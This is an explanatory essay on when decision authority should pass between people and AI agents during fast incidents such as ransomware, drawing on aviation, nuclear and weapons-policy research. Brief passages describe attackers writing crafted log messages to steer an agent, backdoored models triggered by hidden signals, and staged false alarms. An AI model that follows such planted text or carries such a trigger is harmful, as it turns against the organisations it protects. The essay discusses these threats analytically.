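# When decision authority should shift between people and AI during fast-moving incidents

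## What it means for authority to shift during an incident

Decision authority is the right to make a decision and carry it out without asking anyone else first. In most organizations, people hold that right and machines do what people have decided. This arrangement is too slow for some incidents, such as a cyberattack, a power grid disturbance or a stock exchange crash, in which much of the harm can occur before anyone understands what is happening. For decades, engineers have built machines that act by themselves at such moments. Organizations now face the same choice with AI agents, which are AI models that pursue a task over many steps by using tools and acting on the results. They have to decide when authority should pass to the agent, when it should return to a person, and how.

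Suppose that at 3 a.m. a company's file servers begin to show signs of ransomware, malicious software that encrypts files so that criminals can demand payment for the key. Hundreds of documents are changing names and becoming unreadable. An AI agent that monitors the network can disconnect the servers, which would stop the spread but also halt every overnight process that needs those files. The analyst on call is asleep. The signs could also come from a badly configured backup job, in which case disconnecting the servers would cause the only damage.

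### Authority, ability, control and responsibility

The agent is able to isolate the servers in the sense that it holds the credentials and can use them. Ability also includes the skill to pick the right moment, which is harder to establish. Authority is permission to act. If the company has set an approval gate, the agent may not act until a person says yes, however capable it is.

Control is the actual power to steer events, and the party with authority may not have it. Our sleeping analyst, for example, has full formal authority but no control. *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI-related security risks in critical infrastructure, concludes that effective control may move among operators, AI systems and attackers under pressure, so the party nominally in charge may not determine the outcome.

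Responsibility means having to answer for the result. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), a proposal for giving AI agents verifiable identities, separates responsibility from the right to act. Ownership ties an agent to an accountable human, while delegation gives the agent a temporary, limited right to act. In the paper's example, Alice lets her agent trade up to $50,000 between two set times, after which the right lapses and Alice remains the owner. The company could similarly let the agent isolate up to five servers between midnight and 7 a.m., with the head of security answering for what it does. In a sensible design, nobody has authority beyond their ability, or responsibility for decisions they had no authority or means to influence.

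Authority also differs from autonomy, as *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026) points out in a study of supply chains. An agent may investigate an alert for an hour without supervision and still need a person's approval before it disconnects anything. A household circuit breaker can cut the power without anyone's approval, but that is the only action it can take.

Organizations differ in how clearly they divide decisions between people and automated systems. *A Structuration Approach to Theorizing Cybersecurity Practice* (2026) describes an Australian bank where automated systems match known threats at scale and people make the decisions that affect service. The bank's chief information security officer personally decided on a 48-hour service takedown. Under that rule, a person would decide whether to disconnect the file servers, since doing so interrupts service. An Indonesian organization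 in the same work acknowledged that "the decision maker is not yet clear." When authority is unclear during an incident, a person and an AI agent may each wait for the other, or both may act at once. Barnes, Ghaleb and Hassan (2026), in *From Assistance to Agency*, a paper on AI agents in software delivery, warn that unclear authority between an agent and an on-call engineer can delay the fix or produce conflicting actions.

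### Levels of automation

The older literature uses scales to describe how work is divided between people and machines. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) introduced the best-known scale, which has ten levels. At level 1 the human does everything. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves, at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto, at level 7 it acts and then informs the human, and at level 10 it acts and ignores the human. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) applied such levels separately to four functions (acquiring information, analyzing it, selecting a decision and implementing the action). A security system can therefore collect and analyze logs with no human involvement but need human approval to isolate a server, which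 is level 5.

A level fixed in advance doesn't specify when the level should change. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, illustrates this with aircraft navigation. Pilots usually steer by hand during takeoff, give the automation part of the job in the climb and often all of it in cruise, and may take some of it back for landing. A designer who had to assign each function permanently to one party would have no practical option. Inagaki therefore argues that deciding "who does what" is insufficient without "and when." The file server example shows a related weakness. A five-minute veto at level 6 is a real safeguard when the analyst is awake, but if the analyst sleeps through the message, level 6 has the same effect as level 7, and at level 5 nothing happens until morning.

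The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman has a more basic objection to the scales, which Gao, Xu and colleagues (2025) relay in *Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)*. He argues that a single line from manual to automatic wrongly implies that more automation must mean less human control, and he treats the two as separate dimensions. For example, a company can let an agent act instantly and still control it tightly through narrow limits and a working off switch.

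### Four kinds of shift

Authority can shift toward the machine or toward a person, and either party can start the shift. Lu and de Winter (2015), in *A review and framework of control authority transitions in automated driving*, used these two distinctions to sort transitions between a driver and an automated car into four categories. The same categories apply to other incidents.

| | A person starts the shift | The machine starts the shift |
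|---|---|---|
| **Authority passes to the machine** | Before going to bed, the analyst gives the agent the right to isolate servers until 7 a.m. | A combat aircraft's computer warns the pilot of a collision with the ground and takes over if the pilot does not respond. |
| **Authority passes to a person** | The analyst wakes, sees the agent isolating healthy servers and withdraws its right to act. | A nuclear plant's operating system detects a turbine trip and returns to manual operation. |

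A trigger is the condition that moves authority from one party to the other, and a takeover occurs when a person assumes authority that a machine held. In the two examples where the machine starts the shift, the automation follows fixed rules. Inagaki describes the aircraft system. The plant example, a General Electric reactor design, comes from *Adaptive Automation*, a review by O'Hara and Higgins (2020) for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

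Lu and de Winter consider a shift riskier when the party receiving control did not ask for it. A driver who decides to take the wheel is usually ready to steer, but one whose car hands back control because its sensors cannot cope with an accident ahead may be looking elsewhere, and a poor response can end in a serious crash. The operators in the reactor example face a similar problem, because they get the work back just as the plant becomes abnormal. Lu and de Winter would let a car take control without consent only where inaction would get the human hurt, as when a driver has a heart attack. O'Hara and Higgins cite work suggesting that operators can accept a machine taking over to do what they failed to do, but are more reluctant when it stops them from doing what they want.

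Leaving every shift to the person also has drawbacks. O'Hara and Higgins note that requesting help adds to the operator's workload, often when it is already high. If the machine starts the change, the operator avoids this extra work but can be distracted or disoriented. The laboratory studies that Inagaki reviews, all on fixed-rule automation, had mixed results. In one, people managed resources more efficiently when they decided when to switch the automation on. In another, leaving the choice to the person appeared less beneficial when workload could change abruptly. In a third, tired participants were less likely to use automation when they should have. A sudden alarm at 3 a.m. is closer to the conditions in the second and third studies than to those in the first.

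### Human response and the time budget

A person responding to an incident has to notice it, understand it, decide what to do and act. Noticing and understanding belong to what researchers call situation awareness: perceiving what matters, grasping what it means and foreseeing what comes next. The total can then be set against the time budget, which runs from the first usable sign of trouble to the point after which acting no longer prevents the harm:

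*T*(notice) + *T*(understand) + *T*(decide) + *T*(act) ≤ time budget

Suppose the phone takes 4 minutes to wake the analyst, who then needs 12 minutes to log in and read the evidence, 5 to decide and 2 to disconnect the servers. If the ransomware needs 15 minutes to reach everything of value, the analyst's 23 minutes are too many. These figures are invented, and real incidents vary widely in speed. People's response times vary too. The simulator studies that Lu and de Winter cite suggest that a driver needs from 7 to 40 seconds to take over, even when already awake and in the seat.

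The breakdown shows where time might be saved. People can respond faster if a louder phone helps them notice the incident, a clear summary helps them understand it, and a decision rule agreed on beforehand helps them decide. But whether a person can answer in time does not settle who should decide. Even when they can, the machine may be the better choice, because files go on being lost while it waits for them or because tired people misread evidence. If the machine is often wrong and its action does lasting damage, it may still be better to leave the decision to a person who will answer too late.

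A rough calculation makes the second case concrete. Let *p* be the probability that the attack is real, *H* the net harm that immediate isolation would prevent, and *F* the cost of a false intervention, meaning a machine's action in an emergency that does not exist. If no person can respond in time, acting has the lower expected cost when

*pH* > (1 − *p*)*F*, or equivalently *p* > *F* / (*F* + *H*).

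If isolating the servers would save $950,000 in a real attack and cost $50,000 in a false alarm, the agent should isolate them when an attack is more than 5 percent likely. If the same servers hold a hospital's medication records, the agent has just as much time to act, but a needless disconnection may be as harmful as the attack, which would raise the threshold to 50 percent.

Reversibility affects *F*. A team can reconnect an isolated server, perhaps within minutes, but cannot restore a wiped one that had no backup. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) calls for stricter limits on irreversible tasks, such as deleting a database or executing a trade. Revoking an agent's authority afterward removes its right to act but does not undo the effects of actions it has already taken.

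Inagaki analyzed this kind of problem more fully for an aircraft whose engine appears to fail during takeoff. Below a critical speed, V1, the pilot should abort; at or above it, the pilot should continue and then make an emergency landing. The pilot has one or two seconds to recognize the alert, analyze the situation, decide and start to brake. Inagaki's model allows for false alerts, for pilots who misread the situation or hesitate, and for some errors being worse than others. Within the model, neither permanent human authority nor full automation is best. The pilot should decide when the aircraft is far below V1, and the computer should decide when the speed is almost at V1 and the pilot may hesitate. In between, who should decide depends on the situation. Replacing the message "Engine failure" with a plain "Go" or "Abort" would support the pilot directly, but in later experiments by Inagaki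 and two colleagues, better displays alone did not make decisions as accurate as letting authority shift did.

Recent work on AI considers the same variables, but has so far produced more proposals than tests. *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* (2026), a review of computer models that track physical systems as they run, raises the question of how to allocate authority according to the model's validity, its uncertainty, safety limits and the consequences of an action. *Agentic AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) outlines a system that would either respond to a suspicious login automatically or send the case to an analyst, depending on uncertainty and on how much its component agents disagree. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (2026) offers a mathematical model of when to return authority to people. In the model, full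 delegation is cheaper to run but one AI-caused incident can set off others, and the best time to bring a human back depends on that trade-off. Using the model in practice would require reliable incident records and a measured effect of supervision, which few organizations are likely to have.

### Fixed-rule automation and AI agents

Much of the evidence on shifting authority comes from fixed-rule automation, which performs a preset action when a preset condition holds. Its designers can list in advance what it may do and can often estimate how often it will act wrongly. An AI agent has wider discretion because it decides what to do as it goes, and may read logs, form a theory of the attack, and try one tool after another. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) attributes part of this discretion to instructions, which are often vague and leave the agent to interpret them. For example, "Protect the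 file servers" could mean isolating one machine or disabling every account in the company.

*Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026) observes that users specify the outcome they want far more explicitly than they specify who may decide what along the way. The agent then has to choose whether to act, ask, wait, interrupt, refuse or transfer control, while allowing for slow replies and actions already under way. Asking a person does not help if that person lacks the context, time or expertise to answer.

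Barnes and colleagues also distinguish between an agent's authority over actions within a process, such as repairing faulty code, and its authority over the rules of the process, including approval gates. Fixed-rule systems rarely needed this distinction. In May 2026 they found no publicly documented software-delivery system that gave agents authority over the rules without human approval. At the company with the ransomware, an agent with the first kind of authority could isolate a server, while an agent with the second could rewrite the policy on who must approve an isolation.

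The older evidence therefore transfers only in part. Findings about people carry over fairly well, because a drowsy analyst needs time to understand a situation whatever kind of machine raised the alarm. The error rate of a ground-collision system, however, is a poor guide to an agent that can choose among hundreds of actions, and *F* in the calculation above is hard to estimate when nobody has listed what the agent might do. An attacker can also manipulate the agent directly. Barnes and colleagues warn that crafted log messages could steer an agent's repairs, and in a ransomware attack the intruder may well be able to write to the logs.

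### Four positions

Those who want people to keep the decision argue that the agent should wake the analyst and wait, because a person can consider what is missing from the data and be held accountable for the result. If the analyst responds too slowly, they say, the company should improve its staffing and alarms.

In machine-first action, a machine acts without waiting for approval but within limits that people set in advance. Supporters of this approach reply that people should make their decision when they set those limits, and that at 3 a.m. the agent should isolate the servers and report afterward.

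A transfer-of-control strategy sets in advance who holds a decision, for how long, and who holds it next. For example, the agent might call the analyst, try a deputy after three minutes, isolate the servers itself after six, and return the decision to whoever answers first.

The remaining position is to halt the process, for instance by blocking all changes to files. The aim is to put the servers in a safe state, where the harm won't grow for a while, so that people have time to decide.

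## The case for keeping the decision with people

Supporters of this position want machines to inform and recommend, and a person to make every consequential decision. In the ransomware example, the agent would recommend isolating the servers, then wait for a person to approve it. Supporters would still let the agent sort alerts and search logs without asking, because a mistake in that work does little damage until somebody acts on it.

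### Origins in aviation

This position has a long history in aviation, where Charles Billings of NASA's Ames Research Center called it human-centered automation. In *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, Billings (1991) reasoned that pilots are responsible for a flight's safety and must therefore remain in command of it. To command, they have to be involved, and to be involved, they have to know what the automation is doing. *Human-Centered Aviation Automation* (Billings, 1996) drew on incidents and a few serious accidents in highly automated aircraft. In a later book, Billings associated the main problems with the automation's complexity, coupling (a change in one part affects others), autonomy and opacity. The automation he wrote about was far simpler than an AI agent, but an agent can have all four properties too.

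On this view, an analyst who can only press "yes" or "no" on a phone has formal authority but is not in command. For the analyst to be in command, the agent also has to show what it saw, what it has done and what it plans to do next.

Amy Pritchett, who heads aerospace engineering at Penn State, restated the legal argument at a 2026 conference (Aerospace America, 2026). Under US aviation rules, the pilot in command is responsible for the outcome of a flight however much automation is in use, even when flying the aircraft remotely. She said the pilot can delegate authority to the automation and revoke it, but "cannot delegate responsibility for the safe outcome."

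### Context the machine lacks

A person may know relevant things that aren't in the agent's data. The analyst might remember a colleague complaining that afternoon about the new backup job, or know that the hospital next door depends on one of the servers. In *Losing the Loop*, an essay from the US National Defense University, Annett and Giordano (2026) make a similar division, in which AI contributes speed, scale and prediction, while people contribute context, judgment and accountability.

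Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) argue in *Resilience Meets Autonomy* that AI copes well with variation that resembles its training data, but that crises in power, water and transport systems often involve cascading failures nobody modeled. They add that stress and information overload narrow human attention and increase misjudgments, and conclude that neither people nor AI is good enough alone. Their paper synthesizes earlier research and does not test the claim.

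According to Pritchett, technical malfunctions occur on roughly 20 percent of normal commercial flights, and pilots usually handle them routinely. Accident statistics miss this work because they include only the cases in which pilots failed. A planner who looked only at accidents would therefore underestimate what an organization loses when it removes people. But these pilots are awake, trained and already following the flight, so the figure is weak evidence of how an analyst who has just woken up would perform.

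The context argument is also weaker against a modern AI agent than against fixed-rule automation. If someone recorded the change to the backup job, an agent with access to the change log could find it faster than the analyst could. People keep an advantage when nobody wrote the information down or when the decision depends on whose interests should come first.

Even a system that only makes recommendations can influence the outcome. Annett and Giordano report that early decision-support systems in military surveillance narrowed the options people considered before any human review began. If the agent offers the analyst "isolate now" and "isolate in five minutes," the analyst may never consider suspending the backup job. Keeping the decision with people therefore requires giving the analyst access to the underlying evidence and time to question it.

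### Someone must answer for the result

If an AI agent disconnects a hospital's medication records and a patient dies, the family and the regulator will want to know who made that decision and why. The agent cannot lose a license or pay damages. Supporters conclude that the person who will be held responsible should make the decision, since it is unfair to blame people for choices they had no part in. People who expect to be held responsible for a decision also have a reason to prepare for it.

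Responsibility alone does not require a person to approve every action, because Pritchett's rule explicitly allows a pilot to delegate authority. A head of security could answer for limits set last month just as a pilot answers for engaging the autopilot. Responsibility does seem to require that this person understood what they were delegating, had the power to refuse, and can still revoke that authority.

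Pritchett was criticizing current practice, in which designers let automation act freely and expect a person to watch for rare faults and take over instantly, a job that people do badly. An approval gate can be unfair in the same way. If the analyst has only ten seconds and one line of text to make the decision, the gate mainly determines who gets the blame.

### Errors that cost more than delay

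Waiting usually leaves the option of acting later, but some actions can't be undone. This favors asking a person when the damage from a mistake would be large compared with the harm that builds up while waiting for a decision.

Section 1 compared acting with not acting when nobody could respond in time. Suppose now that an analyst is awake and can answer within a few minutes. As before, *p* is the probability that the attack is real and *F* is the cost of a false intervention. Let *C* be the wait cost if the attack is real, and *d* the share of false alarms that the analyst recognizes and stops. Assume for simplicity that the analyst approves every justified action. Acting at once has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*F*. Asking has an expected cost of *pC* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)*F*, because the company pays for the delay in a real attack and for whatever false alarms the analyst misses. Asking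 is therefore better when

(1 − *p*)*dF* > *pC*.

Suppose an attack is 80 percent likely, waiting for an analyst costs $100,000 if the attack is real, and the analyst catches half of all false alarms. Isolating the servers by mistake costs $50,000, so asking first saves an expected $5,000 in errors but costs an expected $80,000 in delay. The agent should isolate them without asking. If it instead proposes to wipe the servers, which have no backup, a mistake might cost $2 million. Asking first would then save an expected $200,000 for the same cost of delay, so the agent should wait.

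The figures are invented, but they show why a sensible approval rule applies to particular actions rather than to whole incidents. During the same incident and with the same evidence, an agent can be allowed to isolate a server but not to wipe it. The argument also depends on *d*, because an analyst who approves everything stops no false alarms, so asking for approval only adds delay.

### Attackers who exploit automatic responses

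The calculation treats false alarms as accidents, but an attacker can cause them on purpose. If intruders learn that the agent isolates any server on which 200 files are renamed within a minute, they can cause an outage without working ransomware by renaming 200 harmless files. At $50,000 per false isolation, 19 of these false alarms would cost the company $950,000, as much as isolation would save in one real attack. An attacker might also use the outage as a distraction, or trigger so many false alarms that the company turns off the automatic response.

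Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) notes that the US policy on autonomous weapons, which the next part of this section describes, lists jamming, spoofing and decoys among the possible causes of failure. Sharma and Pursiainen describe a more direct form of manipulation, in which attackers tamper with an AI model so that it behaves normally until a hidden signal triggers harmful behavior.

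Requiring a person's approval makes it harder for an attacker to predict whether a staged incident will provoke a response. The analyst may become suspicious because the renamed files are all empty, or because this is the third alarm since midnight. Fixed-rule automation is especially vulnerable because it responds the same way every time, so an attacker can learn the rule by trial and error. An AI agent's responses vary more, but it also reads more material that an attacker could have written to manipulate it.

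Attackers can exploit people as well as AI agents, which limits this argument. A company that always waits for approval is predictably vulnerable at 3 a.m., and an intruder can hide a real alarm among hundreds of false ones. The risk that attackers will provoke an agent into disconnecting systems is a good reason to limit how often it may act alone and how much it may disconnect. It justifies requiring human approval for every action only if people are harder to fool than the agent.

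### How rules express the position

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include safety components in road traffic, electricity, water, gas and digital infrastructure. The Act became law in 2024 and phases in its duties over several years. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, watch for anomalies, interpret its output correctly and stay aware of their tendency to rely on it too much. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its output and stop it in a safe state. Sharma and Pursiainen point out that the Act does not prohibit fully automated operation. Article 14 generally requires that people be able to intervene, not that they approve actions in advance, so a grid controller that acts in milliseconds could comply if its operators can supervise and stop it.

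The central requirement of the US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) is that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." A weapon that cannot complete its engagement within the time and area its commander intended must break off or get further input from an operator. Operators also need clear feedback on what the system is doing and clear procedures for switching it off.

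Under the 2023 Department of Defense directive, most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and approval again before the military fields them. The directive exempts some defensive systems from this review, but not from its human-judgment requirement. Under an operator's supervision, these systems may select and engage objects such as incoming missiles to protect a staffed base or a crewed ship from attacks that are time-critical or too numerous to handle one by one. An earlier edition permitted similar defenses but expressly ruled out selecting humans as targets. The 2023 text reaches a similar result by limiting the exemption to "materiel targets."

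Experts disagree about when people must exercise the required judgment. Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* interprets the standard as an ability to understand, intervene in and override a system. An article in War on the Rocks locates human judgment mainly in the decision to authorize force before anyone deploys the weapon. The article notes that the directive prohibits no type of autonomous weapon, and that even many conventional weapons have no continuous human oversight once in use. The second interpretation is close to machine-first action, so we can't tell from the phrase "human judgment" alone who will hold authority during an attack.

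Sometimes only policy keeps a person involved. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, some weapons can already operate fully autonomously, but the military fields them as semi-autonomous systems. A policy change could remove the requirement for human approval without any modification to the weapons.

That policy has come under pressure in 2026. In March, Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) warned that a January Pentagon memo had apparently dropped the human-judgment requirement. On June 5, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and annual reviews after that. The memorandum calls for AI systems to be controllable, but it defines this as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective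 action, without including prior approval. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reported that Senator Ruben Gallego questioned whether so short a deadline left time to analyze the risks to US troops. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reported that a Senate committee has meanwhile backed a bill that would write the human-judgment standard into law and specify what weapons need: a means for operators to intervene or end an engagement, fail-safes that allow manual control, and records of how they selected targets.

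Directive 3000.09 does not cover cyberspace capabilities, so it would not apply to the ransomware case even on a military network. Civilian organizations largely set their own rules. TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026) describes human approval as a common safeguard for AI agents, but one that experts do not always recommend now that companies expect to run thousands of agents. The case for approval is clearest for actions that stop legitimate work, such as disabling an administrator's account or isolating a production machine. The Australian bank in Section 1 similarly has people make the decisions that affect service. Sharma and Pursiainen would also require approval for restoring and reconfiguring infrastructure after a failure, because switching something back on too early can cause further harm.

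### Approval that arrives too late

The main objection is that approval gives people no control if it comes too late. The analyst in Section 1 took 23 minutes to approve a response, but the ransomware needed only 15 to do its damage. The approval requirement only kept the AI from acting in time, when it was the one party that could have. Critics add that waiting is also a choice that can do harm, and that it can be the wrong one when an attack is probable enough.

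Supporters reply that the organization should limit the agent's authority in advance instead of handing over the whole decision. It could let the agent isolate one server for 30 minutes or block new logins from a suspicious address, but require approval for anything larger or longer. Directive 3000.09 similarly eases the review of fast defensive weapons but limits what they may target and keeps an operator supervising them. Annett and Giordano propose mandatory human checkpoints at predefined escalation thresholds.

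The reply is reasonable, but it is a partial concession, because the machine acts first for every action on the permitted list. Supporters and opponents of machine-first action would still disagree about how long the list should be and what should happen when an incident doesn't fit it. Someone who wants to keep decisions with people would have the agent wait in that case, even if waiting causes considerable harm. Narrow authority may also fail to contain an incident. If ransomware is spreading from 40 servers at once, an agent that is allowed to isolate only one of them can do very little to stop it.

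### What would defeat the position

The case for keeping the decision with people would be much weaker if serious incidents routinely exhausted their time budgets before a well-staffed team could respond, and small, reversible actions couldn't give the team enough time. It would also be much weaker if people at approval gates rarely caught the machine's mistakes, which would bring *d* close to zero. The same is true if AI agents, tested on unfamiliar incidents and against attackers trying to provoke them, made fewer harmful errors than people with the same evidence.

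The responsibility argument is harder to refute with data, because it is partly about what people owe one another. Someone could accept that an agent makes better decisions on average and still want a human to decide whether a hospital loses its records. But if courts and regulators could reliably hold people to account for the limits they set for the agent in advance, the argument would no longer be a reason to have someone approve the action during the incident.

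## The case for letting the machine act first

If an attack takes 15 minutes and the analyst needs 23 to respond, people can affect the outcome only through decisions they make before the attack begins. Supporters of letting the machine act first therefore want the head of security to decide in advance which servers the agent may isolate, on what evidence, how many at once and for how long. The agent then acts within those limits without asking for approval. People review each intervention afterward, reconnect any server it should have left alone, and adjust the limits.

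Supporters of letting the machine act first argue that people often can't use the authority an approval gate gives them. Inagaki cites the engineer William Rouse, who noted that a person with enough spare attention to instruct and monitor an aid could probably do the task with little help. People are therefore least able to call on the machine when they most need it. In reply to the responsibility argument in Section 2, supporters say it makes little sense to blame someone for an accident merely because they formally held all the authority, if they had no time to decide.

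### Warning compared with acting

*Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems* (Inagaki and Sheridan, 2012) uses a mathematical model of fixed-rule automation to compare automatic action with a loud warning, which some readers might prefer even if they accept that people are slow. In the first case, the vehicle ahead brakes hard and the driver behind may not have noticed.

The situation is either unsafe (U) or safe (S), and the driver is either braking (A, for "acting") or not braking (NA). Quotation marks around a symbol indicate the machine's judgment, which may be wrong. For example, *P*("U"|S) is the probability that the machine judges a safe situation to be unsafe. The machine checks the road first and does nothing if it judges the road safe. If it judges the road unsafe, it checks the driver and intervenes only if it judges that the driver is not braking.

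Suppose the road really is unsafe and the driver really is not braking. The machine has to get both judgments right. If its two kinds of error are independent, the probability of that is *P*("U"|U) · *P*("NA"|NA). A warning then prevents the accident only if the driver responds to it:

*P*(warning prevents accident) = *P*("U"|U) · *P*("NA"|NA) · *P*(person acts|warning)

Automatic braking does not depend on the driver's response, so the last factor disappears:

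*P*(action prevents accident) = *P*("U"|U) · *P*("NA"|NA)

Since the missing factor cannot exceed 1, acting always prevents at least as many accidents as warning, even if the machine's judgment is poor. But the machine may also intervene when the road is safe and the driver has no reason to brake. This takes one wrong judgment and one correct one:

*P*(false intervention) = *P*("U"|S) · *P*("NA"|NA)

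The same formula applies to a false warning, but that annoys the driver, whereas needless emergency braking may cause a rear-end collision.

The machine might also brake for a driver who is already braking, with probability *P*("U"|U) · *P*("NA"|A). This hardly matters in a car, because the car can easily sense the brake pedal. It could matter more on a company network, where an agent may not detect that an analyst is already copying files to safety, and would then interrupt the copying by isolating the server.

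Letting the machine act first can prevent more accidents than warning the person, but it can also cause many false interventions. Suppose, as an invented example, that the machine recognizes 95 percent of emergencies, mistakes 1 percent of safe situations for emergencies, and correctly detects 99 percent of the time that an inactive person is not acting. People respond in time to 70 percent of warnings. The machine makes 100,000 checks, 100 of them during real emergencies, and the person is never already acting. Automatic action prevents 100 × 0.95 × 0.99, or about 94 accidents, while warnings would prevent 70 percent of those, or about 66. In the 99,900 safe situations, automatic action also causes 99,900 × 0.01 × 0.99, or about 989 false interventions.

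Letting the machine act first thus prevents 28 more accidents but causes 989 false interventions. This is worthwhile only if a missed emergency does more than about 35 times as much harm as a false intervention, ignoring the harm from false warnings. Because emergencies are rare, only about 9 percent of the machine's interventions would be in a real emergency, even though it classifies 99 percent of safe situations correctly.

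The threshold also depends on how often people respond to warnings:

| Warnings that people respond to in time | Accidents that warnings prevent | Extra accidents that acting prevents | Cost ratio above which acting pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 89 | 5 | about 210 |
| 70% | 66 | 28 | about 35 |
| 0% | 0 | 94 | about 11 |

In Section 1's example, isolating the file servers saved $950,000 in a real attack and cost $50,000 in a false alarm, a ratio of 19. With the error rates above, the agent should warn rather than act during the day if an analyst responds to 70 percent of warnings in time. It should act at 3 a.m., when nobody responds, so the same company can have good reason to use both arrangements.

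The machine can reduce false interventions by collecting evidence for longer before it decides. Inagaki and Sheridan point out that this delay makes a warning less useful, because the driver has less time to react. A machine that acts by itself can wait longer, since it doesn't need to leave time for the driver to react.

### Blocking what a person is doing

In Inagaki and Sheridan's second case, a driver is about to change lanes while a faster car approaches from behind. The machine now looks first for signs that the driver intends to change lanes, perhaps more frequent glances at the side mirror, and then checks whether the maneuver is safe. Besides warning the driver, it can resist the maneuver in two ways. Under hard protection, it ignores the driver's steering for a while and the driver cannot override it. Under soft protection, the steering wheel becomes stiffer, but the driver can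 still change lanes by applying more force.

With A now meaning that the driver is about to change lanes, the probabilities of preventing an accident are:

*P*(hard protection prevents accident) = *P*("A"|A) · *P*("U"|U)

*P*(soft protection prevents accident) = *P*("A"|A) · *P*("U"|U) · *P*(person gives up|resistance)

Hard protection prevents the most accidents. If the lane change is safe, hard and soft protection both wrongly resist it with probability *P*("A"|A) · *P*("U"|S), but only soft protection lets the driver override it.

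In driving-simulator experiments by Inagaki and two colleagues, drivers readily accepted automatic braking but did not fully accept hard protection, which blocks the driver's action. They were reluctant even though hard protection prevented more accidents than warnings did and the experimenters had set up the machine to make no errors. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest soft protection as a remedy, because the machine can start the shift in authority and the person can reverse it.

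Soft protection has a weakness in cybersecurity, because the person the machine is resisting may be the attacker. Suppose the agent makes anyone deleting backups type a reason first. A careless administrator might reconsider, but an intruder with a stolen password will type something and continue. The case for hard protection is therefore stronger here than in a car, at least for a few destructive actions.

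Another worry is that people will stop paying attention. Inagaki (2011), in *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent ‘Erroneous’ Behaviour*, reports that automatic emergency brakes in Japan at the time only reduced the damage from a collision, because regulators feared that drivers would rely too heavily on brakes that prevented collisions. Inagaki doubted this, because emergency brakes work for only a few seconds, so a driver would gain almost nothing by relying on them and would risk death. This argument does not apply to a company that installs automatic containment, because the company can save money every night by cutting its night shift.

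The machine can also complete an action that a person has begun. In 1995, the pilots of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, pulled up as soon as they heard a ground-proximity alert, but forgot to retract the speed brake they had extended. Inagaki argues that retracting it automatically could have prevented the crash, since it is hard to imagine a pilot wanting maximum thrust and the speed brake at once. Pilots would probably accept this more easily than hard protection, because it helps them do what they already intend.

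### Authority that changes within seconds

The takeoff model in Section 1 supports machine-first action, but only for part of the takeoff. Inagaki's 2000 proof compares the expected loss under each arrangement after an engine-failure alert. It accounts for the risk that full automation acts on a false alert and the risk that a pilot left to make every decision mistakes a blown tire or a bird strike for an engine failure.

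The case for letting the computer decide gets stronger during takeoff as the aircraft nears V1, the highest speed from which it can safely stop. A pilot who hesitates early still has runway left to stop on, but the same hesitation just below V1 can carry the aircraft past that speed. This result depends on the model's assumptions and on having a quantity, like speed, that shows how close the last chance to act is. Incident responders rarely have such a clear measure, though in a ransomware attack the share of files already encrypted might serve as a rough one.

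A simulation of a nuclear plant emergency also favored giving the machine more authority. Furukawa, Niwa and Inagaki, whose work Inagaki summarizes, simulated the response to a ruptured steam generator tube at three levels of automation. The operators and automation finished fastest on average at level 6, where the machine acts unless a person vetoes it in time. Level 7, where the machine acts and then informs people, put the least mental load on the operators. Level 5, where a person must approve the machine's action, was best on neither measure. But the operators were simulated, and the study covered only one procedure.

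### Ground-collision avoidance in fighter aircraft

The best practical evidence comes from the F-16 fighter. About 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths occurred when pilots flew working aircraft into the ground, often while disoriented or unconscious. According to Air Force Magazine, the US Air Force installed six different warning systems, but the accident rate per flight hour did not change. Unconscious pilots could not respond, and others ignored the systems or switched them off because the warnings came too early. In the model's terms, *P*(person acts|warning) was too low.

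In 2014 the Air Force began installing the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), the fixed-rule system mentioned in Section 1. As the FAA VAIL Project explains, it has two main parts, a monitor and a controller. The monitor predicts whether the aircraft will hit the ground by comparing its recovery path with a stored terrain map. If the path is about to meet the ground, the controller rolls the wings level, pulls up at five times the force of gravity and returns control to the pilot. The pilot sees two converging arrows and hears a warning before the controller acts. The pilot can pull harder than the system does, and can also disable it.

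The trigger depends on the time left before impact, because a fixed altitude could be too low in a steep, fast dive. To set it, pilots flew toward the ground at many angles and pulled up when they reached their own limit, about 1.5 seconds from impact. The designers made the system act later, with 0.25 to 0.8 seconds of reaction time left, which is too late for an unaided pilot but enough for the computer. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, call the margin between the pilots' limit and the last possible recovery the "nuisance budget."

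The system acts only after an alert pilot would already have pulled up, which largely avoids false interventions. A pilot's inaction at that point is strong evidence that something is wrong. An agent guarding file servers has no comparable evidence, because an analyst who has done nothing may be asleep or may know that the activity is a harmless backup job.

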